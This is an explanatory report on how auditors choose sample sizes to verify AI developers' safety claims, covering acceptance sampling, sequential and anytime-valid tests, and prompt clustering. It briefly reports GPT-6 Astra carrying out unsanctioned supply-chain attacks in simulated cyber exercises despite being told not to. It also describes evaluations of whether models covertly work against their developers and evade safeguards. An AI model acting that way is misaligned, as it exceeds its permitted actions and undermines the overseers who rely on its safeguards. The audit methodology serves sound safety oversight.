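# Sample sizes and prior information in third-party audits of AI developers' safety claims

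## What does a third-party audit of an AI developer check, and why does it rely on samples?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation checks whether the company's statements about safety are true. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They usually release a new model with a "system card", a report of test results and safeguards, and several also publish policies on how they handle incidents or dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these documents are accurate, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

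Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define this kind of audit as checking whether specific claims are true (verification) and evaluating the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep, secure access to non-public information. Questions of sample size arise mostly in verification, because it tests a definite claim. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. An example is "Our model refuses at least 99 in 100 requests of this type"; "Our model is safe" is too vague to qualify.

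### How an audit differs from neighbouring activities

Developers test their own models, often with better access than any outsider gets, but the testers work for a company with a launch date to meet. Brundage and Dreksler's group describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. An auditor may run the same tests or check the developer's records of them, and either way the result comes from someone with less to gain from a pass. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, likewise lists confirming a company's evaluations or claims as one purpose of outside assessment.

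Red teaming, one of several methods an auditor can use, is a search for failures. Testers attack the model with the inputs that seem most likely to make it misbehave, and follow up any weakness they find. One successful attack proves that a failure exists. But because testers choose inputs this way, their success rate does not measure how often ordinary requests cause misbehavior.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. A European report, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, lists it separately from testing, inspection and verification. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, or it can only establish whether a particular claim was true. Certification is still some way off for the most advanced models. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in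 September 2026 that no standard yet existed even for what a rigorous audit involves.

Hardly any audits of AI developers exist under a strict definition. Brundage and Dreksler's group concluded that auditing as they define it did not exist at the end of 2025, although they counted a few outside reviews as early cases at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. People in the field use "audit" more loosely, for most outside assessments that test a developer's claims.

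### Claims about behaviour and claims about conduct

Some safety claims about a model's behavior amount to a failure rate, meaning the share of all the requests of some kind that users might send that would get a bad response. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured such a rate before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the model simulated cybersecurity exercises, with its cyber safeguards turned off, and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

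Other claims concern what the company did, such as that it held the safety review before launch, dealt with every incident on time, or kept a monitoring system switched on. Auditors can't verify these claims by prompting the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on procedures and controls as on the model. Its example is whether a company's monitors cover all the places where it runs its models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, took this wider view in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses companies rather than single models. The participating firms supplied non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. Such breadth is unusual. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*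 (2026) that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both the process of building and running a system and the outcomes it produces.

Two invented claims, one of each kind, show why the difference matters for sampling.

- **The request claim.** A developer states that its model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 100 requests of a defined kind. It has written down which requests belong to that kind and what counts as harmful.
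- **The ticket claim.** The same developer states that its staff reviewed all 400 incident tickets of the past year as company policy requires. A ticket is the entry that staff open when something has gone wrong, and the policy might ask, for instance, that a second person examine each one within a week and record a decision.

An item that counts against a claim is called a *failure*. For the request claim, a failure is a harmful answer, and for the ticket claim, it is a ticket without a proper review. The request claim allows for some failures, so the auditor has to judge whether there are too many. But a single failure makes the ticket claim false as stated, even if the auditor then decides that one lapse in 400 is tolerable.

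### Why nobody can check everything

A full check of the request claim is impossible even in principle. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different twenty-word requests. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Models' answers are also usually partly random, so the same request can get a harmless answer one day and a harmful one the next. And because the developer keeps changing the system, Brundage and Dreksler's group warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

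To check the ticket claim, an auditor could open all 400 tickets in a day or two and see whether the box marked "reviewed" was ticked. But to find out whether a review took place, and whether it was the review the policy describes, the auditor has to read each ticket, compare it with system logs and perhaps talk to the reviewer. If that takes three hours a ticket, which is a plausible guess, the whole set would take one person 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks.

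Outside evaluators have had nothing like that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. More documents would not solve the problem either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

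The auditor therefore takes a sample, and must first choose a *sampling frame*, the list or process from which the sample comes. For the ticket claim, the frame is the company's list of tickets, so even reading all 400 would not reveal an incident for which nobody opened a ticket. For the request claim, it could be a log of real user traffic or a written procedure for generating requests. Evaluators disagree about which is better. Chiodo wants auditors to sample the model when it does not appear to detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the evaluation nonprofit Transluce, is not convinced by random samples of real interactions, because they do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. A sample of traffic measures the failure rate in present use, while auditors can use constructed requests to test uses that have not occurred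 yet.

### The request claim in numbers

Suppose the auditor tests 200 requests and gets no harmful answer. How much does that show?

The auditor wants to estimate the unknown *failure rate*, the share of all requests in the frame that would draw a harmful answer. The auditor can learn about it from 200 requests only if they form a *random sample*, in which chance alone decides the selection and every request in the frame is equally likely to be chosen. If the developer picked the 200, or the auditor took the most convenient ones, a clean result describes only those requests. Kaur (2026) makes the same point mathematically in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two.

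Suppose the sample is random and the true rate of harmful answers is exactly 1%, just too high for the claim. The chance of 200 harmless answers in a row is then 0.99 to the power of 200, so a developer whose claim is narrowly false would get this clean result about 13% of the time. Higher rates make it less likely, and at a rate of 1.5% the chance falls to about 5%. That 1.5% is the 95% upper *confidence bound*, the rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. An auditor who reports such bounds will set them below the true rate in no more than 5% of audits. Here the bound is above 1%, so the sample is consistent with the claim but too small to establish it with 95% confidence. A larger clean sample lowers the bound. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57%.

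The confidence bound makes no use of anything the auditor knew beforehand. Bayesian reasoning does. It starts from a *prior*, the auditor's probabilities for the failure rate before the sample. To keep the sum small, let the auditor consider only two possibilities, a rate of 0.5%, which would make the claim true, and a rate of 2%, which would make it false, and begin by thinking them equally likely. A clean sample of 200 has a probability of 36.7% in the first case and 1.8% in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is about 21. In words, the result is 21 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining the two is

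posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and with even odds at the start the result is 21 to 1 in favour of the claim. The *posterior*, the auditor's probability after the sample, is therefore about 95%.

A second auditor, who has caught this developer making false claims before, might start with a probability of only 20% that the claim is true. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio is still 21, and the posterior odds are about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%. Both auditors saw the same evidence, but they reach different probabilities because of the developer's *track record*, meaning the results of earlier audits, tests and incidents. The second auditor would have to test more requests to become as confident as the first.

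The confidence bound showed that 200 requests are not enough, but they seem nearly enough in this calculation because the auditor ruled out every rate except two. A rate of 1.2% would also make the claim false, and it would produce a clean sample about 9% of the time, five times as often as the 2% rate, yet the prior gave it no weight. A realistic prior spreads its probability over the whole range of rates, and how it does so can matter as much as the sample.

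### Who carries out these assessments, and what they report

In late 2026 a small group of government institutes, nonprofits and companies does this work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Their tasks cover both kinds of claim. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment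 evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Published information makes it hard to tell how these assessors choose their sample sizes. Brundage and Dreksler's group found that published accounts of third-party work often leave out the methods. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 evaluation results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Outside evaluators did somewhat better than developers, but reporting was very poor overall. Reporting standards are only starting to address these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities,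 makes stating the number of test items a minimum requirement because readers need it to judge whether a test had enough statistical power.

The claim that third-party reports rarely explain their sample size is inferred from how often they omit more basic facts, not from a direct count, and it may be unfair to particular evaluators. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell how precise a reported rate is. Help Net Security's account of the GPT-6 Astra test, for example, gives a rate of 29.2% but doesn't say how many runs there were. With 48 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43%; with 480, from 25% to 33%.

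A small sample is sometimes enough. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that, in a later AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. One success is enough to show that the model can do this, but 12 attempts give only a rough estimate of how reliably it can. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty.

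## How large must the sample be when nothing is assumed about the developer?

An auditor who knows nothing about a developer, or decides to ignore what they know, has only the sample to go on. Manufacturers had a similar problem a century ago, when they had to accept or refuse a batch of parts after inspecting only some of them. They solved it with *acceptance sampling*, in which the two sides agree before any inspection how many parts to test and how many of those can be faulty if the batch is still to be accepted.

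### From telephone parts to munitions

Dodge and Romig, two quality specialists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out the method in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they sought to protect buyers against bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. They later published ready-made plans in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). An inspector draws a random sample of n pieces from the batch, or "lot", and counts the defective ones. If the count is no higher than an allowed number c, the inspector accepts the lot. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece and corrects or replaces the bad ones. Dodge and Romig used the count only to decide what to do next, not to estimate the quality of the lot.

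An AI auditor can copy most of this. After a bad sample of tickets, the auditor can ask the company to check all 400. Nobody can check all the remaining requests, though, so a failed claim about requests stays failed until the developer changes the model or makes a weaker claim. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect, which is optimistic when an inspector has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

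The Second World War gave the method a large boost because the United States had to assure the quality of war material, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). The military's tables became the standard MIL-STD-105. The Army stopped supporting it in 1995, but the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes two civilian successors, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and ISO 2859-1, which also have rules for taking smaller samples after good results.

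Using a single plan from these tables for a safety audit would be a mistake. The tables start from an "acceptance quality level", a failure rate at which a lot should nearly always pass. For a lot of about 2,000 items and a level of 1.5%, the normal plan tests 125 items and allows five failures. A lot with 4% faulty items would still pass about 62% of the time. Buyers who receive a stream of lots get further protection because the scheme becomes stricter after rejections, but an auditor who checks one claim once lacks that protection.

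### The parts of a sampling plan

For a safety claim, it makes more sense to start from the *tolerable rate*, the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still accept the claim. The developer specified 1% for the request claim, but often nobody has specified a rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that neither the EU AI Act nor the other major frameworks they reviewed put a number on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set the number before any testing starts, because how much harm to accept is a value judgement that statistics cannot settle. Setting it first also makes it harder for an auditor to look at the results and then choose a rate that the model happens to meet.

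The *acceptance number* is the largest number of failures that the sample can contain for the claim to pass. The plan consists of this number and the sample size.

A sampling plan has two risks. The *consumer's risk* is the probability that the claim passes when the true failure rate is unacceptable. Auditors can calculate it at the tolerable rate, because a claim with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass. The *producer's risk* is the probability that the auditor rejects the claim when the true rate is acceptable. Dodge and Romig used a consumer's risk of 10%, which they had found most useful in practice. The examples here use 5%.

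The *operating characteristic curve* shows both risks at once by plotting the probability that the claim passes against the true failure rate. Only a complete check produces the ideal curve, which stays at 100% up to the tolerable rate and then drops to zero. With a sample, the curve slopes, and developers whose true rate lies on the slope pass or fail partly by luck.

### The zero-failure plan

The smallest sample for a given consumer's risk comes from a plan that allows no failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p. One test then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, provided the tests are independent of one another. The auditor wants this probability to be no larger than the consumer's risk. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

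n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − rate)

rounded up to a whole number. With a tolerable rate of 1% and a consumer's risk of 5%, that is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 clean tests. This is why the 200 clean requests in the earlier example were not enough.

For small failure rates, ln(1 − rate) is almost exactly minus the rate, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3 divided by the rate. Kaur traces this shortcut, called the *rule of three*, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Conversely, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

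Cutting the consumer's risk from 5% to 1% raises the sample only from 299 to 459 when the tolerable rate is 1%. Lowering the tolerable rate has a much larger effect, because the sample size is roughly inversely proportional to it. With the risk held at 5%, the auditor needs 2,995 clean tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. If a person needs one minute to judge each answer, judging takes about five hours for the 1% claim and about 500 hours for the 1-in-10,000 claim.

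Public test sets are too small for the stricter claims. Of the eight that Kaur compared, seven had at least 299 prompts, but the largest had only 2,100. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of 520 harmful requests, can support a claim about a 1% failure rate. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time.

Testing alone is not an option when the acceptable failure rate is low enough. Levy and Perl note that in aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion working hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule of three to a failure rate of one in a billion runs, which requires about three billion runs without a failure.

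The same paper gives a way to reduce this number for ordinary software. If a mathematical proof covers all but a small share of the inputs, only that share needs testing. If the unproved share is 1%, the sample falls by a factor of 100. This isn't currently possible for large AI models, since Levy and Perl report that exact proofs become unworkable beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. Their preferred tool needs far fewer tests because it assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and uses that curve to calculate how often a score would land in the failing range. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold everywhere, and when it fails, the estimate fails too. A modest sample is least able to check the assumption at the far end of the curve, where the rare failures are.

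### What the number covers

The 299 tests support a claim about the average failure rate over the sampling frame, which can hide a much higher rate in a small group of uses. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) works through a case in which 1% of uses fail 15% of the time, the other 99% fail 2% of the time, and the tolerable rate is 5%. An audit of 400 uses passes this system with a probability of about 85%, and an audit of 1,600 almost always passes it. Passing is the correct verdict on the average failure rate, which is 2.1%. But a sample of 400 contains only about four uses from the small group, so it shows almost nothing about the failure rate there. The auditor would need 31,200 tests to give the small group its own guarantee by sampling in proportion. A separate sample from the group would take far fewer tests, but the auditor can draw one only if they know that the group exists.

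The required sample size also depends on the kind of claim the developer makes. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, an auditor needs 299 tests with no failures. Testing a claim that a model fails half as often as its predecessor takes far more, because both failure rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that if the old model failed 1% of the time, an auditor would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

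### The price of allowing no failures

Under the zero-failure plan, auditors often reject true claims. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed limit, the chance of 299 clean answers is 0.999^299, or 74%, so the auditor rejects the developer's true claim 26% of the time. The model needs a failure rate below about 0.23% to have even a 50% chance of passing.

Raising the acceptance number helps, but the sample has to grow to keep the consumer's risk at 5%. With one failure allowed, the auditor has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

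(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

At a rate of 1%, this sum first falls below 5% at 473 tests. The table shows how likely developers with different true rates are to pass under the first few plans. Each row gives three points on an operating characteristic curve.

| Failures allowed | Tests | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
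| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% | 5% |

Allowing one failure cuts the producer's risk at a true rate of 0.1% from 26% to about 8%. That seems well worth 174 extra tests when a wrong rejection can delay a release or start a public dispute. Dodge and Romig reached a similar conclusion about factory inspection. In one of their examples, with lots of 1,000 pieces, the plan that allowed no defects needed a sample of only 75, but it rejected so many good lots, which then had to be fully inspected, that inspectors checked an average of 340 pieces per lot. Allowing two defects in a sample of 170 lowered the average to 205.

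Under all four plans in the table, a developer whose true rate is 0.5% fails more often than not, even though its claim is true and its rate is half the limit. To reduce the producer's risk to 5% for this developer, the auditor would need about 3,140 tests and would have to allow up to 22 failures. Larger samples are needed when the acceptable and unacceptable rates are close together, because the two are harder to tell apart. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a manufacturing example with an acceptable rate of 5%, in which lowering the unacceptable rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 items to 226.

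A developer who understands this will either make a claim that its model meets by a wide margin or offer to pay for a larger sample. The auditor can't remove the problem but can publish the curve with the verdict, so that readers know how likely a good model was to fail.

### The ticket claim: sampling from a short list

So far the supply of possible tests has been practically endless, but the ticket claim covers only 400 tickets, and the auditor won't read the same one twice. If some tickets are faulty, each proper one the auditor removes slightly raises the share of faulty tickets among the rest.

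Say the auditor wants to be fairly sure of noticing if 20 of the 400 tickets, or 5%, lack a proper review. The first ticket is fine with probability 380/400. If it is, the second is fine with probability 379/399, the third with 378/398, and so on. The probability that n tickets are all fine is the product

(380/400) × (379/399) × … × ((380 − n + 1)/(400 − n + 1))

This is the zero-failure case of the hypergeometric distribution, the standard formula for drawing without putting anything back. The product is 5.1% after 54 tickets and 4.8% after 55, so the auditor needs 55. The earlier formula, which treats every draw as if it came from the full pile, gives 59.

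A difference of four tickets hardly justifies a new formula, but the difference grows as the auditor looks for rarer faults. If four of the 400 tickets are faulty, the auditor must read 211 to have the same confidence of finding at least one, while the simpler formula gives 299. If only one is faulty, the auditor must read 380.

The developer's claim, as worded, allows no exceptions, and no small sample can rule out a single missing review. At three hours a ticket, checking 55 tickets takes about four weeks and checking 380 takes more than twenty-eight. An auditor with four weeks can therefore establish, with a 5% risk of error, that fewer than 20 reviews were missing, and should report that weaker statement instead.

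The smaller count is valid only for a statement about these 400 tickets. If the auditor wants to judge how reliably the company reviews incidents in general, including next year's, the 400 are a sample of what the process produces. Reading all of them would show how last year's incidents were reviewed but would still leave the auditor uncertain about the process. *Attribute Sampling Plans* makes the same distinction between an isolated lot, which calls for the hypergeometric formula, and a continuing stream from one supplier, which calls for the simpler formula.

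### Stopping early: double and sequential plans

A fixed sample size wastes effort when the result is obvious early. If 12 of the first 50 answers are harmful, there is little point in testing another 249.

Dodge and Romig's *double sampling* plans deal with part of this. The inspector takes a small first sample and passes the lot if the result is very good or fails it if the result is very bad. Otherwise, the inspector takes a second sample and decides on the combined count. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a lot of 1,000 items. The single plan tests 134 items and allows three failures. The double plan tests 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one fails, and rejects it if four or more fail. With two or three failures, it tests another 88 and allows four failures in total. The two plans have practically the same consumer's risk, but when 1% of the lot is faulty, the double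 plan needs an average of about 106 tests rather than 134.

The logical end point is to reconsider after every single test. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the standard method, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, here of an unacceptable failure rate against an acceptable one. For the request claim it could go like this:

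1. The auditor chooses an acceptable rate of 0.1%, an unacceptable rate of 1%, and a risk of 5% for each kind of error. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After a harmful answer, the auditor multiplies the ratio by 10, because such an answer is ten times as probable at 1% as at 0.1%. After a harmless answer, the auditor multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
3. If the ratio reaches 19, the auditor rejects the claim. This limit is 1 minus the consumer's risk, divided by the producer's risk.
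4. If the ratio falls to 1/19, the claim passes. This limit is the consumer's risk divided by 1 minus the producer's risk.
5. As long as the ratio is between the limits, the auditor runs another test.

The auditor can work out the stopping points before the audit. A model with no failures passes at test 326. One failure postpones the pass to test 581, because it takes about 254 harmless answers to offset a harmful one. A single failure is never enough for a rejection, since it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10 and rejection requires a ratio of 19. A second failure at or before test 185 leads to rejection. If the second failure comes later, testing continues, and the model passes at test 837 unless there is a third.

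This procedure has nearly the same two error risks as the fixed plan with 628 tests and two allowed failures. On average it needs about 415 tests if the true failure rate is 0.1% and about 250 if it is 1%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with error risks as low needs fewer tests on average at either rate.

The guarantee covers only averages at those two rates. If the true rate is between them, around 0.4%, the ratio has no clear tendency to rise or fall, and an unlucky audit can run well past 628 tests. An auditor with two weeks of access will therefore want to set a maximum number of tests. Counting an audit that reaches the maximum without a decision as a rejection doesn't increase the consumer's risk, but it does increase the developer's risk of being wrongly rejected.

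Sequential testing suits the request claim, where each answer arrives within seconds. It suits the ticket claim less well if the auditor has to book interviews with reviewers in advance. *Attribute Sampling Plans* mentions a similar obstacle in food safety, where a microbiological test can take two or three days.

### Why an auditor can't simply look again

Wald's limits account for the auditor checking the results after every test. Fixed plans are not valid if someone uses them this way, because they don't account for repeated checks.

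Extending a test plan after a failure raises the consumer's risk above the 5% that each plan has on its own. For example, an auditor might run the 299-test plan and find one failure. The developer blames bad luck and points out that the 473-test plan allows one failure, so the auditor agrees to run 174 more tests and passes the model if they are all clean. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first attempt, and the second attempt adds 2.6 percentage points. If the auditor is willing to go on to the 628-test and 773-test plans in the same way, the total reaches 10.7%, more than twice the risk that the auditor would report.

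Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as the data come in is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if there is nothing to find. The test's limit on false positives then no longer holds. This is a risk in AI testing, where people often build test sets of only 10 to 50 cases, choose the next case in light of the last result, and stop when they feel they have seen enough.

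The choice of when to stop collecting data can matter even in a Bayesian analysis, although users of Bayesian methods often say it doesn't. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, cites work showing that they are right only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

The simplest remedy is to choose one plan and keep to it. Another is to use *anytime-valid* methods, which statisticians have developed mostly in the past few years. Their error guarantee holds no matter how often the auditor looks or when they stop. They are easiest to understand as betting. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the model is unacceptable. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the auditor should not expect to make a profit. Under a result called Ville's inequality, the probability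 that the money *ever* reaches 20 times the starting amount is then at most 1 in 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that this bound removes the need to commit to a sample size. An auditor whose money reaches 20 units can stop and pass the claim with a consumer's risk of no more than 5%.

For the request claim, the bets can use the reciprocals of Wald's numbers. A harmless answer multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and a harmful answer divides it by 10. On average, the auditor breaks even at a true rate of 1% and loses money at any higher rate. If every answer is harmless, the money reaches 20 after 332 tests, 33 more than the zero-failure plan needs, but the auditor can keep testing after a failure for as long as time and budget allow. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this is still essentially Wald's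 test, but with only one of the two limits.

The zero-failure plan is a bet of the same kind. The auditor stakes all their money on each answer being harmless. They gain slightly more each time they are right, and reach 20 times their starting money after 299 harmless answers, but they lose everything at the first harmful one.

Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to audits in which the auditor searches for a weak spot, meaning a sizeable group of inputs on which the system performs below a set standard, and changes direction along the way. They test two hypotheses: that the system has no weak spot, and that the auditor's search will find one. In one experiment they audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% standard, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.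 An automated auditor that learned from each result came to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

Sometimes 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. This is consistent with the figure of 299 because failures in these experiments were common. If a system gets four in ten cases wrong in some category, a search that targets that category will reveal it quickly. But no betting scheme can establish in 20 tests that a model fails less than once in 100.

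Passing a system also took longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has any real power to declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed search pattern often passed systems that had a weak spot. These passes were statistically correct, because a pass establishes only that this particular search would not have found the fault, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system was sound.

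## What counts as one independent test of an AI system?

Requiring 299 clean tests for a 1% failure rate assumes that the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. Test prompts often break this assumption because someone finds a request that nearly draws a harmful answer and writes twenty variations on it. If the model refuses the first variation, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the auditor learns less from the last nineteen than from nineteen unrelated requests.

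In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for families of similar prompts in 15 public test sets or parts of them. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the prompts clustered. All 15 showed some clustering. They then ran four sets of attack prompts on two small models and found that counting every prompt separately overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 299 prompts would count as about 53 independent samples.

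Auditors can avoid this problem when they are able to select at random. If the auditor draws 55 of the 400 incident tickets at random, the earlier calculation for the ticket claim holds even if one careless reviewer handled 50 of the 400. But if the auditor picks five reviewers and reads eleven tickets from each, the audit will miss a careless reviewer outside the five. Similarly, 299 requests drawn individually at random from a log of real traffic count as 299 independent tests, while 299 prompts written from 30 templates count as fewer.

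### Prompts, responses and campaigns

The auditor first has to decide what counts as one test. This *trial unit* can be a prompt, a single response or a whole red-teaming campaign, and the choice can change the audit's result.

Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that, for four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Even if every harmful response came from those four prompts, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive responses, so the request claim concerns the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the model card.

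In a red-teaming campaign, an expert might send a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misapply her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

### How clustering shrinks a sample

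Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of items in a cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a cluster. The correlation is 0 when results from the same cluster are no more alike than results from unrelated prompts, and 1 when prompts in the same cluster always give the same result. The *effective sample size* is the number of items divided by the design effect.

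Suppose an auditor writes 30 templates and ten variations of each, for 300 prompts, and the correlation ρ between results from the same template is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, and the effective sample size is 300/1.9, or about 158. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 1% to about 1.9%. At ten variations per template, the auditor would need about 570 prompts to get back to 1%. If ρ were 1, the 300 prompts would count as only 30 independent tests.

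The formula is designed for averages and only approximates the chance of a clean run. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate. In this example, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would answer 300 independent prompts without a failure about 5% of the time. If the prompts are clustered, that chance is about 12% under the beta-binomial model, or 20% if the auditor puts the effective sample size of 158 into the zero-failure formula. Under the beta-binomial model, 43 templates with ten variations each are enough to bring the chance back below 5%. Using the effective sample size is therefore too cautious here, but an auditor who ignored the clustering would accept more than double the intended 5% consumer's risk.

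Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, used about 45 questions generated from each of a set of rules. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, which reduced several thousand questions to an effective sample size of about 130. Neither study concerns safety, but safety test sets also use templates and repeated answers.

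*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found far less correlation when comparing two models on the same questions, with a median of 0.001 for the difference between their scores. Even a weak correlation can have a large effect when clusters are large. For one pair of models, correcting for it raised the number of questions needed to tell them apart from 432 to 13,621. The conclusions also depended on how the researchers grouped questions into clusters.

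An auditor therefore can't safely borrow a value of ρ from another study, and can't estimate it from a run without failures, because the results don't vary. Kaur's reporting template accepts an upper bound on ρ instead. Writing more test templates and using each one once is simpler, if the auditor can think of enough of them.

### Asking the same thing many times

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster, and several recent experiments tested how much repetition adds. In *The Instability of Safety* (first posted in 2025), Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times across four settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. An automated judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than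 one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared three answers per prompt with 100 at a temperature of zero for GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. For all four models, fewer prompts remained free of failures after 100 answers than after three. The paper describes about 90 prompts, which fits its count of 9,000 answers per model, but the conference version, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives about 225.

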